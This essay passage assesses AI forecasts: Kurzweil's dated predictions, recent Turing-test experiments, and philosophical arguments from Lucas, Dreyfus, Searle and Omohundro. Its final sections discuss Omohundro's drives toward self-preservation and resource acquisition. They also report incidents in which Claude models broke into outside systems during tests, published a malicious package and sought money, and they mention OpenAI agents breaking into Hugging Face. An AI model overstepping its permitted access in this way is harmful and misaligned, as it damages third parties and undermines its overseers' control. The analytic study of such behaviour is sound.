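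One reader complained that Armstrong had tested Kurzweil's law, but not Moore's, against disasters. Armstrong replied that he had tested each model only against the kinds of event it already covers. Kurzweil's curve is supposed to have held through a history full of meteor impacts, so a few more should not break it. That is a fair answer, but the test still depends on someone's sense of what could easily have happened. It also covers only alternative pasts, so a trend that would have held in all of them may still run into a physical limit next year.

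### Scoring the forecasts for 2009 and 2019

If Kurzweil's law covers only computing, it passes the check much as Moore's law does, and most of his forecasts depend only on that narrower version. Armstrong and colleagues therefore give more weight to his record. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned had found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%) in one count and 127 of 147 (86%) in another.

Armstrong split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit to rate them. Nine of the eighteen people who offered submitted ratings, according to his *Assessing Kurzweil*. Each rated as many statements as they could, in a different random order. Since 2009 was clearly a round figure for "ten years from now", a statement that had come true by 2011 still counted as true. One volunteer rated all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the 531 ratings,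 but weighting the volunteers equally changed the results by only about one percentage point.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. This time 34 people took part and made 3,078 ratings.

| Rating | Forecasts for 2009 | Forecasts for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

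The combined share of "true" and "weakly true" fell from 42% to 24%. In the second test the assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, which they rated false. All five concerned virtual reality or simulated presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. A commenter on Armstrong's 2009 results, posted as a second *Assessing Kurzweil*, thought Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware or biology. For example, carbon nanotubes had not replaced silicon chips, but speech recognition and translation apps had become good enough for everyday use shortly before 2019. The commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted this just by extending trends in those fields.

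Armstrong expected the 2019 score to rise, because most of the statements will stay true once they become true. But a timeline prediction includes a date, and Kurzweil himself has explained why timing matters. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he began studying technological change because he saw many technology businesses fail through bad timing, even when they built what they intended. A prediction may also come true late for reasons that have little to do with the forecaster's reasoning. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would be remote by 2019, and both predictions seemed to come true a year later because of the pandemic.

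Armstrong and colleagues call 42% after ten years an impressive score because many of the statements were quite specific, such as the prediction that people would harvest idle computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. But they had no measure of how obvious each statement was in 1999. Commenters on the results pointed out that easy predictions can raise a score, and that a dozen predictions restating Moore's law will probably succeed or fail together. One suggested asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's new predictions they agreed with, then comparing the results ten years later. Another, who had read the book in high school when it came out, remembered marking agreement or disagreement in the margins and offered to look for the copy.

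### How one forecast can score 0, 50 or 100%

Some of the gap between Kurzweil's counts and the volunteers' ratings may come from differences in what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil forecast that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers received this as two statements, and one volunteer rated the first false and the second true, which gives a score of 50%. If the forecast counts as one prediction and every part has to be right, the score is zero. If an assessor calls it "weakly true" because half of it came true, and counts that as a success, the score is 100%.

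Commenters disagreed about whether to count Kurzweil's forecast about roads as two predictions. One argued that "A, though B" makes two independent claims. Another replied that a forecast of intelligent roads mainly for long distances already implies ordinary local ones, so the second half adds almost nothing. The second view seems better, since the half about local roads, which came true, only described the roads of 1999.

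The same problem affects larger samples. Before recruiting assessors, Armstrong rated ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five at least partly true. A reader who rated the same ten but required every part to be right gave Kurzweil 10 to 20%. Splitting a prediction into separate claims can also lower the score, because if three claims depend on a fourth that fails, the assessor counts four failures where Kurzweil might count one. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher than Armstrong's nine assessors, with 30% of ratings on the true side and 57% on the false side, though the predictions were not randomly ordered.

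None of this seems enough to justify Kurzweil's own figures. Even excluding "cannot decide" ratings, only 228 of the nine volunteers' 473 ratings, or 48%, were on the true side. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing deserves more trust than his personal judgement, because his self-assessment suggests that he does not learn much from his mistakes.

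### Predictions from a fictional character

Kurzweil's book also contains conversations with Molly, an imaginary woman who describes her life as the century goes on. Armstrong and colleagues treat characters' reactions to machines as a scenario, even though they accept that a story is not a prediction, because the author implies that real people would react similarly. They extract the claims that people will perceive feelings in AIs even when the AIs are quite unlike humans, and that humans and AIs will form lasting social relationships that hold their mixed society together.

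The authors thought the first claim quite solid in 2014, because people already attributed feelings to storms and trees, and had believed simple chatbots to be sentient. Many people now meet its condition. In a Finnish experiment from May 2026, described in the next part, 18% of the 66 people who registered used language models daily and another 29% weekly. The experiment does not quite test the claim, though, because Kurzweil's scenario is about people who know they are talking to a machine. Participants often looked for emotions, memories and personal tastes to identify the human, so anyone the model fooled may have credited it with feelings, but only because they took it for a person.

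The second claim is more doubtful. Armstrong and colleagues cite arguments that an AI might be too alien for human social pressure to control. So far, developers have not relied on such pressure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training. This gives little reason to expect social ties to control AIs as Kurzweil predicted, but it does not refute his scenario, because no society yet has AIs as long-term members.

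### A Turing test by 2029

In a later book, Kurzweil forecast that a machine would be able to pass a Turing test by 2029, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). In the standard version of the test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and must say which is the person.

A machine first passed a controlled test of this kind in 2025. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives a fuller account, covering 1,023 games with students and online workers. The 73% depended on a prompt that told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With only basic instructions, GPT-4.5 won 36% of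 its games. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, which shows that the interrogators could catch a weak machine.

Even the 36% error rate among interrogators was enough to meet Turing's forecast that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. He expected this by about 2000, which was some 25 years too early. Kurzweil's forecast came true about four years early, unless it requires a harder test than this one.

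Because five minutes split between two conversations is short, Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators correctly identified the human in 41% of the games against GPT-5 and 44% of those against Meta's LLaMA, both with the persona prompt. These rates are still no better than guessing, but GPT-5's margin was narrower than GPT-4.5's had been. Nobody knows whether the change of model or the extra time narrowed it.

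Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit and got the opposite result. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average, and only one of 37 mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They also ran Turing's proposed benchmark, a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games (43%). By Turing's standard, a machine passes if it fools people as often as the man does. GPT-5's 41% would meet it, although the comparison is rough because the interrogators were different. GPT-4-Turbo was an old model by 2025, and it was prompted to write formally, which may have given it away.

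The Finnish experiment used a newer model and no time limit. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it would have been trained on much less Finnish than English, and because everyday Finnish differs from the written language. They asked the model to write its own persona prompt so that its success would depend less on a researcher's skill. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but only two of the 23 judgements that relied on it were correct.

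With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be as high as two in three, so the result doesn't show that they had no ability. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, which removed one possible clue. Still, the result counts against the suggestion by Temtsin and colleagues that other language models might fail as GPT-4-Turbo did when interrogators have unlimited time.

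Specialist judges may be harder to fool. Segersven and Henttonen report that in an earlier test with rock climbers, a model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or training. If Kurzweil meant a machine that could pass as any kind of person before any judge, these experiments do not settle whether he was right. But he forecast "a Turing test", and by that wording his prediction came true several years early.

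## How can claims without a date be tested?

Kurzweil's forecasts named years, so volunteers could score them once those years had passed. Claims about obstacles to AI, or about AIs in general, usually have no date, and some come from philosophers who didn't mean to predict anything. To test such claims, Armstrong and colleagues first extract a statement that evidence could refute, then look for unstated assumptions that the argument depends on. They accept that the original author may reject the extracted statement, because they want to draw testable statements from a large philosophical literature.

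### Lucas and the Gödel sentence

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that AI is impossible. In any formal system that contains arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "there is no proof of G in this system". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas held that a machine could never recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, whereas people supposedly can by reasoning about the system from outside.

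Nobody can test Lucas's claim directly, because he sets no limit on what a machine can do. Armstrong and colleagues trace his argument to the intuition that self-referential sentences cause real trouble for anyone building an AI, and they extract a weaker prediction: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs".

They also find that Lucas implicitly treats a machine as an ideal formal system that already knows everything it could ever prove. Real programs, like people, prove only a little of what they could, and people hold inconsistent beliefs without their reasoning collapsing. The disagreement is therefore about whether a program on a real machine is more like an ideal system or a person. Muehlhauser found a similar gap in a 1961 book by the librarian Mortimer Taube, who used the same theorem against AI. Taube never seems to explain why the theorem would prevent a machine from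 being intelligent but not a human brain.

Self-reference does not seem to have held up AI so far. Lean, the proof-checking language mentioned earlier, is a formal system with unprovable sentences of its own, but AI systems have still written long proofs in it. However, the phrase "a problem" is vague enough to cover almost anything. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, Anthropic admits that it had relied too heavily on its models' statements about their own beliefs. A defender of Lucas could call that a problem with self-reference, although it has nothing to do with Gödel's theorems.

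Armstrong and colleagues warn against distorting a claim. They cite Arthur Schopenhauer's list of debating tricks, which starts with stretching an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own. They recommend finding the most reasonable testable version of a claim before asking whether it is true. That version is often much weaker than the original argument seemed. For example, Bruce Edmonds argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This still allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever face, even though it sounds like a proof that AI is impossible.

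Even a carefully extracted prediction may test only the intuition behind an argument. If self-reference never causes machines trouble, Lucas can still insist that they lack minds, because he never said what they would fail to do.

### Dreyfus on ambiguity and disappointment

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, made claims that need much less interpretation. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He repeatedly found early success and bold forecasts followed by stagnation. In 1957 Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, the chess program he had developed with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over a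 decade, and researchers had mainly learned how complicated language is.

Dreyfus thought that people avoid these difficulties by using context without spelling it out. He borrowed an example from the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. When readers see "The box was in the pen," they know at once that "pen" means a playpen, because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. A program would need that fact and countless others, and Bar-Hillel dismissed the idea of giving a computer a universal encyclopedia.

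Dreyfus thought more facts would not be enough. The meaning of each word depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings depend on that word. A program that has to fix every meaning exactly before it can continue will go in circles. People avoid this by making a meaning only as precise as the task requires. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd, or "stand a mile away" to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

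Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" and think he was often right for the right reasons. The optimism did fade. Muehlhauser reports that in 1966 a US advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. By the early to mid-1970s, most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be. The pattern partly repeated in the 1980s, when companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that imitate specialists' decisions in narrow fields.

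The case worries Armstrong and colleagues because they regard Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider whom people in 1965 had good reason to doubt, yet the Dartmouth organisers, whom they had judged far more credible, did worse. But Dreyfus may not have been such an outsider. Armstrong and colleagues say that nothing in his background suggests expertise in theories of mind, but Muehlhauser notes that his arguments came from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. This training was relevant because much of his paper is about how people notice, recognise and understand things. His case against machine translation also relied on Bar-Hillel and Anthony Oettinger, both respected researchers in the field, so a reader in 1965 who wanted to trust translation experts could have found some who agreed with him.

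A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2* (2013), where Armstrong first posted the case, compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock, since anyone who always says "never" will look good whenever progress is slow. Armstrong answered that Dreyfus had also explained what was wrong with the programs of the time. That seems a good reply on translation, but it is weaker on chess. The AI researcher Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), found Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess entirely muddled.

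### Did Dreyfus mean all digital computers?

Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus went wrong by pushing his claims to extremes. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", that nobody could yet take any direct step towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run building them would require "non-digital automata". By 2014, digital computers could beat every human at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

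Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more charitably. He thinks that when Dreyfus says something is impossible for a "digital computer", he often means one programmed with the symbolic methods of the day, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. This reading has some support, since Dreyfus accepts that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device, including the brain. He rules this out only in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

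Other passages are harder to explain away. Dreyfus writes that a digital computer lacks tolerance for ambiguity "by definition". He also denies that machine learning would solve the problem, because learning a language already requires the human abilities that computers lack. His arguments work best against symbolic programs, but he drew a conclusion about the machines themselves. In 1988, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart did distinguish the symbolic school, which used logic, from a rival school that simulated neurons and used statistics and learning. But Armstrong and colleagues don't allow later clarifications, so this distinction can't be used to defend the 1965 paper.

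The two readings lead to different verdicts on most of his claims, but not on chess.

| Claim in 1965 | If it is about symbolic programs | If it is about all digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Computers cannot use context to settle ambiguity as flexibly as people do | Largely right | Wrong, because language models do this routinely |
| There will always be chess games that people can win and machines cannot | Wrong in practice, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching through moves | Wrong in practice |
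| Early success leads to optimism and then disappointment | Right in the 1970s and again after the expert systems boom | Not true of language models so far |
| Intelligent machines will have to be non-digital | Right that they needed a different approach | Wrong about the hardware, at least for conversation and mathematics |

Language models easily handle sentences like the one about the playpen, and they could hardly have passed for human in the Turing tests described earlier without using context. Training adjusts a network's numerical settings until it predicts text well, without giving it Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia as a list of facts to search. The words in a passage then influence one another without any rule that fixes each meaning first.

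This is close to something Claude Shannon suggested in 1961, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes with approval. Shannon imagined a computer that worked naturally with patterns and "vague similarities", and whose individual components had no simple function. Both men expected this to need a different kind of computer. A different kind of program turned out to be enough, given far more computing power than anyone had in 1965.

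The claim about disappointment is still unresolved because it has no deadline. Todd's comparison showed that recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, the reverse of the pattern in 1965. If progress slumps later, forecasts could again turn out to be too optimistic.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 argument is harder to test because it applies even to a machine that behaves perfectly. Searle imagines a program that converses in Chinese as well as a person does. He then imagines himself alone in a locked room, following the program's written instructions by hand and producing the same answers as the computer would. Searle knows no Chinese, so he concludes that nothing in the room understands it, and that running the right program is therefore not enough for understanding.

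Armstrong and colleagues list the assumptions behind the Chinese room argument. The room must preserve the relevant features of the program, and intuitions about the room must be a good guide to programs. It must also be true that the room only manipulates symbols and that people do something more. Some philosophers doubt these assumptions, and the argument gives doubters no reason to accept them.

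No machine's behaviour could refute Searle, so the authors turn to the remarks and intuitions around his thought experiment. They extract three predictions:

- Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people to design better AIs.
- Supporters of symbolic AI wrongly credit simple programs with understanding, and their approach will fail.
- Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions.

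In 2014 they judged the first two correct, citing the move away from symbolic AI, and said it was too early to judge the third.

The prediction about symbolic AI has held up well. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, could respond sensibly to "pick up a big red block", but it could not use the concepts in that command in a more general environment. Systems that could discuss almost anything did eventually appear, but they learned from data. However, the prediction does not follow from the Chinese room. Armstrong and colleagues admit that mistakes in the AI research of 1980 should be irrelevant to a pure thought experiment.

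Armstrong and Sotala seem too generous about the prediction that philosophy may help. The decline of symbolic AI shows that one approach failed, not that philosophers helped anyone find a better one. The people who built language models had no agreed theory of understanding. It is also hard to see what could refute a claim that something "may help".

For the prediction about brain-like components, Armstrong and colleagues imagine two teams racing to build an AI that passes the Turing test. One team uses standard programming on a computer, and the other builds with brain tissue or something similar. If Searle is right, only the second team's machine might understand anything. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that imitating understanding is harder without having it, so the second team should be more likely to win. The prediction depends entirely on this added assumption. Searle assumes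 that the first team could succeed completely and doesn't say how hard that would be.

Neural networks on digital chips make the prediction harder to score. Their design is partly inspired by the brain, and they succeeded where symbolic programs had failed. If "brain-like" refers to how a system is organised, their success supports the prediction. But the chips are ordinary, and a person in Searle's room could, given enough time, work through a network's arithmetic on paper. For Searle, a neural network is therefore just a program, so the machine that passed the Turing test in 2025 belonged to the team without brain-like parts.

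The second reading is closer to Searle's view, and under it the result counts against the added assumption. Either imitating understanding without having it is easier than the authors assumed, or the program has some understanding and Searle is wrong. The result does not settle the race, because no team with comparable resources has tried to build a conversational machine out of brain tissue.

### Omohundro's AI drives

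Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AIs "of any design", once built, will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies drives and expects them unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example is a highly intelligent chess computer. Nobody programs it to seek power or survival, but more hardware would help it win, and it cannot win games if someone switches it off.

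Armstrong and colleagues divide this claim into a weak version, that an AI of ordinary design could develop such drives, and a strong version, that it very likely would. They consider the weak version almost certainly true. Each step makes the chess computer better at chess, which is consistent with its original goal. Only unusual or specially designed goals would safely prevent such drives from developing. The strong version needs several further assumptions.

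One of Omohundro's claims is that AIs will turn themselves into expected utility maximisers. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Omohundro relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that others can exploit any agent that does not choose this way. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up where they started with less money.

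Armstrong and colleagues reply that an agent might still have good reasons not to become a maximiser. No real agent can calculate the expected utility of every action, so it would get only part of the benefit. A maximiser sacrifices everything its utility function leaves out, so an agent that does not fully understand its own values could lose some of them for good. The losses from exploitation may also be small. People occasionally buy a pointless extended warranty, but they don't usually let someone take their money again and again. A group of agents might also agree not to become maximisers in order to get along. The strong claim therefore assumes that the advantages of becoming a maximiser outweigh these reasons, which is most plausible where competition is fierce.

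The strong claim also assumes that maximisers are alike. Any series of choices maximises some utility function, however strange, so calling an agent a maximiser does not predict what it will do. General statements about these agents hold mainly when their goals are fairly simple. A desire for more resources is dangerous only if an agent will sacrifice other things, such as human lives, to get them. Armstrong and colleagues find this plausible but unproven.

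Armstrong and Sotala test the strong claim that AIs will develop certain drives by using humans as possible counterexamples. If AIs could have any motivation that a human can have, then a theory about intelligent agents in general should fit people too. But many people don't try to become more rational, and many turn down high-powered careers. Defenders of the claim must assume either that AIs will have different motives from these people, or that these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

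This objection is weaker than it looks. Someone who turns down a promotion to spend time with their children is giving up resources for something they want more, as any sensible agent would. People also learn slowly and die fairly young, so they gain less from self-improvement than a machine might. Still, the examples show that an agent can want other things more than power, which is enough to cast doubt on a drive that overrides everything else.

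Armstrong and colleagues also see some support for the view that most AIs would be dangerous, because its defenders have found flaws in every quick rebuttal. That is weak evidence, since the defenders were judging replies to their own theory. More usefully, Armstrong and colleagues suggest treating the drives as economists treat supply and demand curves. A simplified model may be wrong about every real AI but still prompt designers to explain where and why their system differs from it.

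### Evidence from real models

Anthropic examined four incidents in 2026 in which its Claude models entered outside computer systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Its only assigned goal was to find a piece of secret information as part of an exercise, but along the way it looked for money to pay for something it needed.

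This resembles the chess computer in that a narrow goal led the model to seek money and access that nobody had asked it to seek. That supports the part of the weak claim about resources, but it does not show a drive for self-preservation, which would lead a system to act to stop people from switching it off or changing it. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness, because the models kept trying to solve their task even when this could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

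Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, tried to hide evidence or coordinated with each other. Some models tried to stop the task. One internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the systems were real, although it usually continued when researchers reran parts of the episode. These results are only weak evidence against a general drive for power or survival, because the exercises did not threaten to shut down or alter the models. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and it has agreed to let the independent evaluator METR investigate.

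The strong claim is about how likely such behaviour is, which four incidents cannot show. Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident is better evidence. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. So the behaviour was common in this situation, where the task had no permitted solution, but it was not a fixed feature of capable models. The newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying their results to the real world.

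The lower rates do not refute Omohundro either, because he makes an exception for drives that designers counteract. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, and thinks this may explain some of the improvement. Testing the strong claim about self-preservation would require capable, goal-directed systems without such training, and a situation where they could reach their goals only by avoiding shutdown.
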